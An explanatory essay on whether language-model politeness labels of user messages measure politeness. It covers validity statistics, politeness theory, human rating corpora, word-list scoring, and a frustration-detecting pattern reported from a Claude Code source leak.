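# Language models as classifiers of the politeness of their own inputs: do the labels measure politeness?

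## The question and the measurement terms it needs

Researchers and AI companies now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to classify the politeness of messages that people send to these same systems. The model receives a message with a short instruction and returns a label such as "polite", "neutral" or "rude". Labels for thousands of messages provide data on how people talk to AI and how AI responds to different tones, but it is less clear whether the labels measure politeness.

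The procedure starts with a message to the *subject model*, the model whose inputs or behaviour someone wants to study. A *labeller* then assigns the message a category. The labeller can be the subject model itself, another model from the same company, an unrelated model, a person or a word list. Finally, an analyst counts the labels or relates them to something else, usually how the subject model responded.

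*Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath, 2025) provides a simple example of a model classifying the politeness of its own inputs. The researchers drew 20,000 English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo to label each one polite or non-polite. They had the same model rewrite every prompt in the opposite tone, kept the 15,961 pairs whose lengths stayed within five tokens of each other (a token is a word or a piece of one), and sent both versions to GPT-4-Turbo for an answer. The model had labelled 20.8% of these prompts polite. Answers averaged about 490 tokens, and those to the polite versions were about 14 tokens shorter. The researchers deliberately used one model to label, rewrite and answer the prompts. They reasoned that because the model was the subject of the experiment, the classification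 should make sense from its perspective.

That is a fair reason if the aim is to learn what GPT-4-Turbo does with prompts it labels polite. It is a weaker reason for studying politeness itself, because the model may be sorting by something that usually comes with politeness, such as the word "please" or a chatty subject.

### Six messages

Six short, invented messages to an AI assistant show the difficulties. The comments beside them are meant as illustrations rather than findings.

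- (a) "Fix the bug." Hard, because it contains neither a courtesy nor an insult, and people disagree about whether a bare command is rude.
- (b) "Could you please fix the bug? Thanks!" Easy: the wording and the intention point the same way.
- (c) "Great job, genius. You broke it again." Hard for anything that goes by words, since "great job" and "genius" are praise until the next sentence arrives.
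- (d) "You keep missing the null case." Fairly hard. It is a complaint, and it says "you", but it may be nothing more than a useful bug report.
- (e) "Translate: 'You are an idiot.'" Easy for a person, who sees that the user is quoting. A labeller that reacts to "idiot" will get it wrong.
- (f) "Please write an insulting letter to my neighbour." Hard, because the user is civil to the assistant and wants help being nasty to someone else.

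Some of the trouble comes from differences in the categories, because a labeller could follow three schemes perfectly and give the same message three different labels. Alavi and colleagues label everything that is not polite "non-polite", whether or not it is overtly rude, so (a), (c) and (d) would probably all get that label. *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior* (Jagannathan and Mirchandani, 2026) treats sarcasm and rudeness as separate tones, so (c) would not be labelled "rude". The instructions for labelling Reddit comments in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) define abuse as an attack on a person or group and exclude disagreement and criticism of ideas, so (d) probably would not count as abuse.

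### What people use the labels for

The simplest use of the labels is to estimate *prevalence*, the share of messages that are polite or rude. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) had two models label 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT conversations that users had made public, then checked and corrected the labels by hand. Among prompts that asked for something, the share with a politeness marker fell from 16.2% in 2023 to 10.9% in 2025. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) track politeness and other attributes across 249,834 Claude.ai conversations.

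A count can be right even when some of the labels behind it are wrong. If the labeller wrongly passes (c) as polite and wrongly marks (d) as rude, the total number of rude messages is still correct. Comparing two counts is harder, because the errors have to be similar in both. If users had replaced "please" with a gentler phrasing with no obvious marker, a label that depends on markers would show a decline in politeness that never happened. Šekrst and Karlić code for the presence of markers, so the decline they found is in markers. They also warn that ChatGPT's users in 2025 were not the same population as in 2023.

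A more ambitious use of the labels is to estimate the *effect of tone* on the model's answers, which makes the label the supposed cause instead of the result. Every mistake puts a message in the wrong group, and the differences between groups can be tiny. In one comparison, *Mind Your Tone* (2026) reports 76.47% accuracy for the rudest prompts and 75.82% for the politest. The label must also respond to tone alone. Suppose a labeller tends to call terse coding requests like (a) rude. Coding questions get long answers, so rudeness will seem to lengthen answers even if tone has no effect. In Alavi and colleagues' data, technical tasks drew answers about 112 tokens longer than the baseline kind of task, nearly eight times the politeness effect. Their design guards against this error by comparing each prompt with a rewritten version of itself. A study that simply compared the messages a model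 had called polite with those it had called rude would mistake the effect of the task for an effect of tone.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that even a labeller that is right 95% of the time can bias an estimate by any amount if its mistakes correlate with the variables under study. Such mistakes are called *structured errors*.

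The remaining use is to describe *treatment*, or how users address and deal with a model, so it matters who is being rude to whom. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations for hostility towards the assistant. Most came from a site where people try out and compare models. They used a list of hostile word patterns and the output of OpenAI's moderation system, which flags toxic content. To check these detectors, they counted a message only if the user produced the hostile speech in their own voice and directed it at the assistant. This rule excludes translation requests like (e), quotations and role-play. Requests like (f) were a large part of what the moderation system caught. Among 223 messages that it had flagged for harassment and the word patterns had missed, only 8.1% aimed their content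 at the assistant.

(e) and (f) may well belong in the count if the study is about how much unpleasant text passes through a chatbot, but they are false alarms if it is about how people treat the chatbot. If the labeller is also the model whose treatment is being studied, there is a risk of circularity, because the finding may come partly from the model's own labelling habits.

### Construct, validity and reliability

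Psychologists face the same problem when they measure attributes that nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use *construct* to mean an attribute, such as anxiety, that a researcher supposes people have and expects their test scores to reflect. Here the construct is the politeness or rudeness of a message. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the scores reflect the construct and not something else. They say the question of construct validity arises whenever no available criterion fully defines the construct. If "polite" just meant "contains the word please", a text search would settle every case and the question would not arise.

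Their worked example shows how the evidence builds up. A test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. It also correlates .45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, and a test of ambition should correlate with both, so the ambition explanation becomes hard to defend.

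Psychologists later named the two halves of this argument *convergent validity*, which is agreement with other measures of the same construct, and *discriminant validity*, which is the lack of agreement with measures of different constructs. A politeness label should agree with human ratings and, more loosely, with a count of courteous words, but it should not simply follow the message's length or topic. Cronbach and Meehl quantify the second half. If creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, then in a creativity test that correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of the reliable variation (.40 squared) comes from something other than creativity.

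The calculation needs care when applied to politeness, because politeness may really vary with topic. People might be blunter about code, for example. *"You" Is Not Toxic* uses a neater method to separate two properties. It asks a model to paraphrase each comment under one of two instructions, which require exactly the same level of politeness or rudeness. One keeps the word "you" and the other replaces it with "they". If the paraphrases meet that requirement and the label still changes between them, the label depends on the pronoun. Message (d) is the sort of text that could be mislabelled for this reason.

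*Reliability* is whether a measure gives the same score to the same message each time. For a model, Camuffo and colleagues separate three checks: running the same prompt on the same model again, rewording the prompt, and changing the model. A measure that fails them cannot be valid, since its scores depend partly on arbitrary details of the set-up. But passing them does not show that a measure is valid. A rule that calls every message containing "idiot" rude is perfectly reliable, yet it gets (e) wrong and misses (c).

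The usual test of a model's labels is whether they agree with people's. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that agreement shows only reliability, because the model and the humans may be making the same mistake. He describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters judged attraction from transcripts of speed dates, and both took negation as a sign of rejection. Their judgments correlated with each other at .21 to .35, but at only about .12 with whether the two daters exchanged contact details.

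Pita's warning is right, though "only reliability" seems too strong for politeness. Attraction has an outcome that raters can get wrong, but politeness depends at least partly on how people take a message, so their ratings are much closer to the construct itself. A model's agreement with those ratings is convergent evidence. Such evidence is stronger when the two sources of labels have less in common, so agreement between two prompts to one model, which share nearly everything, is weak evidence.

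### Counting the mistakes

*Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are truly positive. *Recall* is the share of truly positive messages that the labeller flags. The two can differ widely, as two results that Pita reports on labelling moral themes in online comments show. When researchers asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each theme, it found about 15 of every 100 comments that human coders had marked as about authority, a recall of 0.15. When they showed GPT-4 all the themes at once, it flagged themes far too often, and its precision was between 0.13 and 0.19.

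The two numbers link the raw count to the true one:

true rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

If precision and recall are equal, the count of positive labels is correct even if many individual labels are wrong, but the two usually differ. In Zeng and colleagues' study, word patterns and the moderation system's harassment flags together marked 3.0% of user messages. Adjusting for measured precision left 0.90% as mistreatment of the assistant. Zeng and colleagues did not adjust for recall. They checked 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four that should have counted under a broader definition, but that sample is too small to support a correction. Because unflagged messages far outnumber flagged ones, even a low rate of misses among them can add up to more cases than the detectors caught.

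"Truly positive" always means positive according to some reference. For most of these checks, the reference was another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and one author re-marked 107 items by hand.

*Cohen's kappa* (κ) handles a different problem: two labellers can agree a great deal just because the thing they are looking for is rare. It is defined as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

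so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Zeng and colleagues' detectors show why it is needed. The word patterns flagged 2.12% of user messages and the moderation system flagged 1.10% for harassment. The two gave the same verdict on 97.2% of messages, which sounds excellent. But detectors with those flag rates would agree on 96.8% by luck, nearly always because both stayed silent, and κ comes to 0.12. The authors do not conclude that one detector is broken. They conclude that the two measure largely different things.

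In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether an assistant had walked away from an abusive user. Any two of the judges agreed on at least 97% of replies. They too present this agreement as a check on the process and say that it is not evidence of validity.

### What no statistic settles

A label can describe the politeness of a message, but the sender's attitude is a separate construct, and the message may not reveal it. "Fix the bug." reads the same whether the sender is in a hurry or contemptuous. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) found a similar limit in *The signal is the ceiling*, where models read baseball fans' written comments on a game and guessed the score out of ten that each fan had given it. The best set-up came within one point 69% of the time. The paper attributes part of the shortfall to bias in the model,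 which a better prompt can reduce, and part to the fans, who wrote about parking and queues but based their scores on other things.

Analysts also cannot use statistics to choose the definition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about text that models write, noting that a good score on a Western politeness rubric does not guarantee behaviour that suits other settings. Cronbach and Meehl make the point more generally, using aggressiveness as an example. If one researcher means open assault by the word and another includes hostility that a person holds back, evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not. People disagree about message (a) in the same way. An analyst who thinks a command without a courtesy is rude and one who thinks rudeness requires an insult can look at the same labels and statistics and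 reach opposite conclusions about the labeller.

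## What politeness is and how human raters score it

Whether "Fix the bug." is rude depends on what politeness is for. In the best-known theory, politeness is a way to avoid offending people. In *Politeness* (1987), Brown and Levinson compared polite speech in Tamil (south India), Tzeltal (Mexico) and English, which are unrelated languages. They found close parallels and concluded that people everywhere are polite for much the same reason.

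### Face

That reason is *face*, the public self-image that people want to keep. *Negative face* is the wish to act without interference, and *positive face* is the wish for approval. A request threatens negative face because it interferes with what the hearer was doing, and a criticism threatens positive face. Brown and Levinson call such acts *face-threatening acts*. Message (d) ("You keep missing the null case.") is a criticism and probably also a request to fix the code, so it threatens both kinds of face.

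In their theory, politeness is what speakers do to soften the threat. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, illustrates the options with someone who wants the dishes washed. They run from the most threatening to the least:

- *Bald on record*: "Wash the dishes." The request is unmistakable and nothing softens it.
- *Positive politeness*: "How about washing the dishes for us?" The speaker appeals to closeness.
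- *Negative politeness*: "Could you do the dishes?" The speaker respects the hearer's freedom to refuse.
- *Off record*: "I wonder if we have any clean dishes." This is a hint, and the speaker can deny having asked for anything.
- Saying nothing.

How much softening an act needs depends on its weight, which is the sum of three factors:

weight = social distance + the hearer's power over the speaker + size of the imposition

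Asking a sibling for the salt involves little social distance, power difference or imposition, so "Pass the salt" is polite enough. Asking a new boss to give up a weekend involves a lot of all three. The same wording can therefore be polite enough in one relationship and curt in another. A labeller that receives only the text of a message has to guess the distance and the power, which makes its task harder.

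Grammar doesn't reliably show how polite a sentence is either. In a rival theory by the linguist Geoffrey Leech, politeness depends on how much an act burdens or benefits the hearer (Haugh and Kádár, *Understandings of Politeness*, 2013). "Make the sandwiches" and "Have another sandwich" are both imperatives, but the second is more polite because it offers the hearer something.

### Objections to the theory

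Researchers who work on Japanese and Chinese have objected that face theory generalises from Western habits. Dimitrova-Galaczi cites the linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto's example of the sentence "Today is Saturday". It threatens nobody's face, yet a Japanese speaker has to end it with *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, and each choice implies a different relationship with the hearer. This kind of politeness is an obligatory recognition of social position rather than a way to soften a threat. Several researchers have since argued that every language has both strategic and obligatory politeness, in different proportions. That seems right, and it means face theory explains only part of politeness.

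The same form can also be friendly in one language and rude in another. Directness can signal closeness in Arabic, but the Center for Intercultural Dialogue (2015) warns that Arabic speakers who are as direct in English may seem brusque. *Studying Politeness across Cultures using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (Li, Hickman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a generous Mandarin invitation that literally means "Come and eat with us, or I will get mad at you!" A labeller with American habits could easily score that as a threat.

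Another objection is that politeness lies in the hearer's evaluation, not in the speaker's strategy. Haugh and Kádár illustrate this with the break-up scene in *The Social Network*. Mark tells his girlfriend Erica that if he gets into an exclusive Harvard club, she will meet people she wouldn't normally get to meet. He thinks he is stating a fact. She hears that she is beneath those people, and she leaves him. Both are American students from similar backgrounds, so culture does not explain why they understand the remark differently. Watts notes in *Politeness* that people can still disagree about whether someone was polite even when analysts add context to an exchange.

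Raters who have never met agree well above chance about clearly polite and clearly rude messages, as the ratings below show. The extreme form of this view, that no message is polite in itself and a label only records somebody's reaction, therefore goes too far. But the view does mean that anyone who uses a politeness label has to say whose judgment it represents.

### Four things a "polite" label can mean

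A "polite" label could describe any of the following:

- *Conventional markers*: the message contains forms that people treat as courteous, such as "please" or thanks.
- *Perceived politeness*: a third party who reads the message judges it polite.
- *Intention*: the sender meant to be polite.
- *Effect*: the addressee felt respected, or at least not slighted.

Three of the messages from the previous section show how far these can come apart. The entries are plausible readings and not data.

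| | (a) "Fix the bug." | (c) "Great job, genius. You broke it again." | (d) "You keep missing the null case." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional markers | None | Words of praise, so polite on the surface | None |
| Perceived politeness | Readers split between neutral and rude | Rude to most readers | Readers split, partly on how they take "keep" |
| Intention | Usually just to get the bug fixed | To mock, or to tease a friend | To report a fault, or to scold |
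| Effect | A busy colleague may not notice, and a new one may mind | Hurt, or a laugh between friends | Useful to one programmer, wounding to another |

A labeller can identify only the markers from the text with any certainty, because intention and effect depend on facts about the writer and the reader that the message may not contain. The same label for (d) can therefore be right under one meaning of politeness and wrong under another.

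Effect also needs a new definition when the addressee is a language model. Researchers can observe changes in the model's output, such as the slightly shorter answers that Alavi and colleagues measured, but the length of an answer is poor evidence of whether the model minds how it is addressed.

### Is a bare command to a machine impolite?

There is a good case that a bare command to a language model is not impolite. In face theory, an act needs softening because it threatens someone's wish for freedom or approval, and if a model has no such wishes, there is nothing to soften. People don't generally think it rude to type two words into a search engine. Even between people, Brown and Levinson accept bald commands in emergencies and in shared practical work, where "Give me the nails" is normal. A coding session looks a lot like shared practical work. The imposition is also close to zero, since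 the request doesn't interrupt anything else the assistant was doing.

There is also a case that a bare order to a chatbot can be impolite. *Politeness strategies and the attribution of intentions* (Brown, 1995) discusses the idea that humans are "inordinately prone" to attribute goals and intentions to each other and to non-humans. Someone who chats with an assistant in full sentences and thanks it for its help is following the norms of conversation, and a sudden bare order breaks them. Politeness also doesn't always need a hearer with face to protect, as "Today is Saturday" showed. A bystander who reads the order may find it rude whatever the recipient is.

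The first case seems stronger for "Fix the bug.", because colleagues would often use the same words with each other. It is weaker for (c), where the user has made an effort to mock. In practice, the available categories may determine the label, since a labeller without a "neutral" option has to mark (a) as either polite or impolite.

### The Stanford Politeness Corpus

In the two largest English collections described here, researchers told raters to imagine a message from a colleague, so the raters did not have to think about machines. The older is the Stanford Politeness Corpus, which Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) built for *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*. They gathered requests that Wikipedia editors left on each other's talk pages and requests in comments on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Raters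 scored 4,353 of the Wikipedia requests and 6,604 of the Stack Exchange ones.

Every item has exactly two sentences, the second of which is the request and ends in a question mark. This gave raters some context and kept the lengths similar, but it also makes the corpus narrow. None of the six example messages would qualify, not even "Could you please fix the bug? Thanks!", because the question comes first. The request is never a bare command, so the corpus provides little evidence about (a).

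The raters lived in the United States and worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They had to pass a paraphrasing test, and the researchers removed raters whose answers looked uniform or random. Each rater read 13 requests at a time, imagined that they came from a co-worker by email, and moved a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". Five raters scored each request.

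People use sliders differently, so the researchers converted each rater's scores to *z-scores*:

z = (score − that rater's average) ÷ that rater's standard deviation

Suppose one rater averages 70 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 10, and another averages 40, with a standard deviation of 20. If both give a request 60, the first rater's z-score is −1 and the second's is +1. A request's politeness score is the average of its five z-scores.

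This removes differences in leniency, but it also makes zero the rater's usual score instead of a neutral point between polite and rude. If most Wikipedia editors are civil to each other, many requests with negative scores will be less polite than most but not rude.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues then sorted the requests into quarters by score and checked how often all five raters had moved the slider to the same side:

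| Quarter of requests | Wikipedia | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Least polite | 62% | 37% |
| Second | 8% | 4% |
| Third | 3% | 6% |
| Most polite | 51% | 46% |

This pattern is partly a result of averaging, because when raters split on a request, its average score is near zero, which puts it in the middle. But randomised scores produced full agreement on fewer than 20% of requests in every quarter, so averaging alone doesn't explain the agreement at the two ends. In the middle half, the five raters hardly ever all agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite.

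The researchers responded by defining the top quarter of requests as "polite" and the bottom quarter as "impolite", and they left the middle half out of their classification tests. The quarters are equal in size, so the effect on agreement can be calculated. Leaving out the middle half raises the share of requests on which all five raters agreed from 31% to 56.5% for Wikipedia and from 23% to 41.5% for Stack Exchange.

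Testing only the clear half of the requests also raises accuracy. The researchers collected three new ratings for each of these requests and checked whether the average fell on the side of the original class. It did for 86.7% of the Wikipedia requests and 80.9% of the Stack Exchange ones, and a classifier built from politeness cues came within three points of both figures. If new raters had matched the original side on, say, 55% of the middle half, their accuracy over all the requests would have been about 71% for Wikipedia and 68% for Stack Exchange.

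Dropping the middle half of the messages is reasonable for learning what clear politeness looks like. But results on the remaining messages are a misleading forecast of how well a labeller will do on ordinary messages, because the labeller will have to label the middle half too.

### Whose ratings?

The Stanford raters all lived in one country, and averaging five ratings hides who gave them. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited raters to match the US population by sex, age and race, and recorded their backgrounds. The politeness part of their dataset, POPQUORN, has 25,042 ratings by 506 people. The texts are 1,372 emails from the energy company Enron and 2,346 versions that other participants rewrote to sound more polite. Raters imagined that each email came from a colleague and scored its politeness from 1 to 5. Each email received 6.7 ratings on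 average.

Agreement was moderate to low. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of Cohen's kappa that can handle many raters and numerical scales, was 0.43.

Pei and Jurgens estimated how much ratings of the same email differed between demographic groups. Black raters scored emails 0.19 points more polite than Asian raters did, and White raters 0.06 points more. The estimate for Hispanic raters was also 0.06 but was not statistically significant. Raters with a college or graduate degree gave scores about 0.14 points lower than those who had finished only high school. Every age group over 25 gave scores 0.08 to 0.31 points higher than 18-to-25-year-olds did. Women's scores were 0.04 points lower than men's.

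They argue that such differences are valid views and not mistakes. Careless clicking would not correlate with age or education, but a group that simply favours the upper end of a five-point scale would produce the same result without seeing any email differently. Raw scores include such habits. The Stanford method's z-scores would have removed most of these differences, because they subtract each rater's own average, but they also remove any real difference in how easily people take offence.

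The gaps between groups are small compared with the differences between emails. Rewriting raised the average score from 2.8 to 3.6, an increase about four times the gap between Black and Asian raters. Gaps this small cannot explain an alpha of 0.43, so differences in overall leniency between groups account for little of the disagreement. Much of it is probably between individuals, as with Mark and Erica. The groups may still disagree about which emails are polite, which these averages would not show. *Aligning with Whom?* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2023) found that Black and Asian raters' average scores for the emails varied more widely than the overall averages, though averages over fewer raters vary more anyway. It also found that language models' scores were closer to those of White raters and women.

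Researchers may be able to raise agreement by telling raters what to look for. Li and colleagues had pairs of native speakers score 5,300 American tweets and 5,300 posts from the Chinese site Weibo, after one researcher had gone through a list of politeness strategies with them. Alpha was 0.53 for the tweets and 0.66 for the Weibo posts. The texts were different too, so the briefing may not explain the higher figures. If it does, the raters agree partly because they learned the same list, and their scores reflect perceived politeness less and conventional markers more.

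### Asking the author

All these raters are third parties, but researchers can also ask the person who wrote the message. In *Authors Should Annotate* (Ma, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a pop-up in a live chatbot asked users multiple-choice questions about what they had just written. The study covers feelings, not politeness, but it is a rare test of how well outsiders can tell what a chatbot user had in mind.

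The comparison used 1,962 questions answered by 327 users. Each question had four options, so guessing would match the author 25% of the time. Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk matched the author on 33% of questions, and hand-picked experts and language models each matched on 42% to 43%. Even when all three experts chose the same answer, they matched the author only 63% of the time, although this happened on only 46 questions. Ma and colleagues also cite earlier work on sarcasm, the difficulty in message (c), in which outside readers who tried to identify what authors had meant sarcastically reached an F1 score of 0.616 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

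The figures probably overstate how badly outsiders read people. A language model wrote the questions and the options, and some options overlap. One user who had asked about dyeing hair with coffee could choose "A bit annoyed" or "Wanting to avoid it" to describe their feelings about the smell, and both might be true. Users also earned eight cents per answer, which rewards speed. Three of the researchers work for the company that runs the chatbot and offers author labelling as a service.

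Even so, the study makes a good case for asking authors what they intended, though not for having them label politeness in general. Mark would have labelled his remark a statement of fact. People may also be reluctant to admit that they were rude, particularly when the company asking makes the product they were rude to. Ma and colleagues accept that some subjective judgments, such as whether a statement is hate speech, need a third party. Perceived politeness is one of these, and only the addressee can report how the remark affected them.

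### What human ratings can settle

The *human reference*, meaning the ratings against which researchers check other labels, is usually an average, and averages are steadier than the people behind them. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters from the reliability r of a single one:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Using POPQUORN's alpha of 0.43 as a rough value for r, with 6.7 raters per email, gives 0.83. The average scores from a new panel from the same population should correlate at about 0.83 with the old ones, even though any two raters often disagree. So we can use the reference scores to tell which of two emails such a panel would find more polite, at least when their scores are not too close.

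An average rating does not show how a particular reader would take a message. An average of 3 out of 5 can mean that everyone chose 3 or that half chose 1 and half chose 5. Researchers who publish only the average or the majority's verdict leave out how much the raters disagreed. If three of five raters find "Fix the bug." rude, a model's label of neutral matches the minority's view, and counting that as the same sort of error as calling (c) polite is misleading. It is better to keep the individual ratings and report the model's performance separately for messages that people agree on and messages that they don't.

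More raters will not settle whether rudeness requires an insult either, and ratings depend heavily on the instructions raters receive. The Stanford and POPQUORN raters judged messages as if a colleague had sent them, but a command that seems curt in an email to a colleague may seem ordinary in a chatbot window. Researchers who want human ratings as a reference for messages to AI have to decide what to tell raters about the recipient, and that decision may determine how messages like (a) are rated.

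## Measuring politeness with word lists and patterns

A *cue-based measure* is a cheaper alternative to human raters that computes a score from words and grammatical patterns in the message. It uses only the text, so it doesn't require information about who the recipient is. It measures conventional markers, which are one of the four things a "polite" label can mean. Researchers usually hope that these markers correlate with perceived politeness closely enough to be used as a substitute for it.

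### From words to a score

Software first searches a message for each cue on a list, such as any word that starts with "thank". It then counts the matches, multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (count of cue 1 × weight of cue 1) + (count of cue 2 × weight of cue 2) + …

The weights can come from human ratings. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues searched their Wikipedia requests for 20 cues, which they call strategies, and calculated the average rating of the requests that contained each one. The average request scores 0, and the standard deviation is 0.7. These are some of their results:

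| Cue | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that you've done them." | 0.87 |
| Deference | "Nice work so far on your rewrite." | 0.78 |
| "Please" in mid-sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 |
| "Could you" or "would you" | "Could you" | 0.47 |
| Hedges | "I suggest we start with" | 0.14 |
| Direct question | "What is your native language?" | −0.27 |
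| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 |
| "You" at the start | "You've reverted yourself" | −0.30 |

"Please" is associated with more politeness in mid-sentence and less at the start of a sentence. The researchers think this is because it usually belongs to an indirect request in mid-sentence but usually introduces an order at the start, where it can seem insincere.

These averages are only rough weights. "Could you" and "please" often appear together, so each one's average includes some of the other's effect, and adding the two averages counts some of each effect twice. A statistical model that estimates all the weights at once avoids most of this double counting.

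### Scoring the six messages

Simple addition can still show which of the six example messages cause problems. The scores below use the Stanford averages as weights and the matching rules in *Politeness Features*, code that imitates the Stanford cues. They leave out the general lists of positive and negative words, whose weights are small.

| Message | Matches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (a) "Fix the bug." | None | 0 |
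| (b) "Could you please fix the bug? Thanks!" | "Could you" (0.47), "please" in mid-sentence (0.49), "you" in mid-sentence (0.05), thanks (0.87) | 1.88 |
| (c) "Great job, genius. You broke it again." | Praise at the start (0.78), "you" at the start (−0.30) | 0.48 |
| (d) "You keep missing the null case." | "You" at the start (−0.30) | −0.30 |
| (e) "Translate: 'You are an idiot.'" | "You", at the start or in mid-sentence | −0.30 or 0.05 |
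| (f) "Please write an insulting letter to my neighbour." | "Please" at the start (−0.30), "my" (0.08) | −0.22 |

The measure gets (b) right but badly misjudges (c), ranking it the second most polite message because "Great" counts as deference. The score for (e) depends on whether the software treats the quotation as a new sentence, but either way it comes from words that the user is only quoting. The polite request in (f) scores below the bare command in (a) because the weight for an opening "please" comes from Wikipedia editors, who often used it to scold each other.

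The other two scores are harder to fault, but they are weak evidence of how polite the examples are. Example (d) would get the same −0.30 if it read "You can ignore the null case." Example (a) gets 0 because nothing in it matched, which doesn't show that it is neutral.

Adding the lists of positive and negative words would not help much. If "idiot" and "insulting" are on the negative list, (e) and (f) each lose another 0.13 for rudeness that isn't aimed at the assistant. If "bug" is on it too, (a) and (b) lose points because of their topic.

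A longer list of cues can fill some gaps. *The politeness Package* (Yeomans, Kantor and Tingley, 2018) describes software for the statistical language R that extends the Stanford cues. The current version has 40 features, including bare commands, so it can detect the form of (a). Someone still has to decide whether a bare command counts as polite or impolite, and by how much.

### How well the cues predict human ratings

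The Stanford researchers' classifier put 79.8% of the clearly polite and impolite Wikipedia requests in the right class when it used only individual words, and 83.8% when it also used the politeness cues. When they trained it on Wikipedia and tested it on Stack Exchange, accuracy fell to 67.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The cues are less accurate without the individual words. *Speech Act Patterns for Improving Generalizability of Explainable Politeness Detection Models* (Aljanaideh, 2025) reports that the cues alone reached 78.8% accuracy on Wikipedia and only about 60% on Stack Exchange. BERT, a small language model from 2018, reached 89.1% and 75.5% after extra training on the same Wikipedia requests. Both methods lost accuracy on Stack Exchange, but the cues ended up much closer to guessing. Messages to a chatbot probably differ from Wikipedia requests even more than Stack Exchange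 comments do, so the weights learned from Wikipedia are a doubtful guide to their politeness.

The R package's user guide (2025) warns that a single politeness score for all situations would be "difficult (or misleading)" to estimate. The package therefore returns a count for each feature, and researchers can train their own weights on texts like the ones they want to study. ConvoKit, a widely used toolkit for analysing conversations, also returns separate features (21, according to Conversational Featurizer's *Politeness Strategies*). A study that reports a politeness score "from ConvoKit" needs to explain how it combined the features.

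A study that uses word lists also needs to explain how it handled message length. The R package can count each cue, record only whether it appears, or divide the count by the number of words. The guide advises against dividing by default, because brevity is often rude in itself. But plain counts can be misleading for chatbot messages, because a pasted document can contain more hedges and pronouns than everything the user typed.

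PoliteLex, the word list that Li and colleagues built for English and Mandarin, has 26 features. Eighteen come from the Stanford cues, and the new ones include taboo words, honorifics and urgent phrases such as "asap". The researchers trained classifiers on the clearest half of the Stanford corpus and tested them on 500 held-out requests:

| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PoliteLex | 61.6% |
| Stanford cues and word pairs | 67.2% |
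| LIWC, a general psychological dictionary | 67.2% |
| PoliteLex, LIWC and a list of emotion words | 68.6% |

The combination beat the Stanford features by seven requests out of 500, too few to show that it is better. A dictionary with no special focus on politeness did as well as features designed to detect it, so these classifiers may be partly learning general tone or topic.

PoliteLex did better than the Stanford features on the researchers' own set of tweets, reaching 71.6% compared with 66.0%. This may be partly because the raters had been briefed on the same politeness strategies that PoliteLex draws on. Weights also differed between languages. Thanks correlated with politeness almost three times as strongly on the Chinese site Weibo as on Twitter, and the ordinary Mandarin word for "you" correlated with impoliteness.

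### The frustration pattern in Claude Code

Companies use word lists too. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reported that Anthropic accidentally released about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant, on 31 March 2026. *Inside Claude Code* reported that Anthropic confirmed the leak and attributed it to a packaging error.

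Claude Code's leaked code included a short pattern that searches each user message for signs of frustration. A reader posted it under Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026). The pattern covers "wtf", "dumbass", "horrible", "awful", "so frustrating", "this sucks", "damn it" and a couple of dozen similar expressions, many of them cruder. An outside developer's copy in docs.rs' *ai-agent 0.88.0* ignores capitalization and returns only yes or no, so all expressions carry equal weight and one match gives the same result as five.

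None of the six messages would trigger the pattern, not even the mockery in (c). "Fix the horrible indentation" would trigger it, and so would "wtf! It is working!", as another Slashdot reader pointed out. This is partly because the pattern targets frustration with the product rather than rudeness, and either can occur without the other.

Most public information about its purpose comes from Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* quotes him as saying that it is one of the signals the company uses "to figure out if people are having a good experience", and that the results go on a dashboard. Two developers who studied the code, Rahat Chowdhury and Alex Kim, said that a match doesn't change how the assistant responds. Kim told Scientific American that a pattern costs almost nothing to run, while a language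 model would be expensive at that scale.

Anthropic has not said how often the pattern is wrong or whether it uses the data for anything else. The leak did not include Claude's web and desktop apps (PCWorld, *Claude Code is scanning your messages for curse words*, 2026), so it doesn't show whether they contain anything similar.

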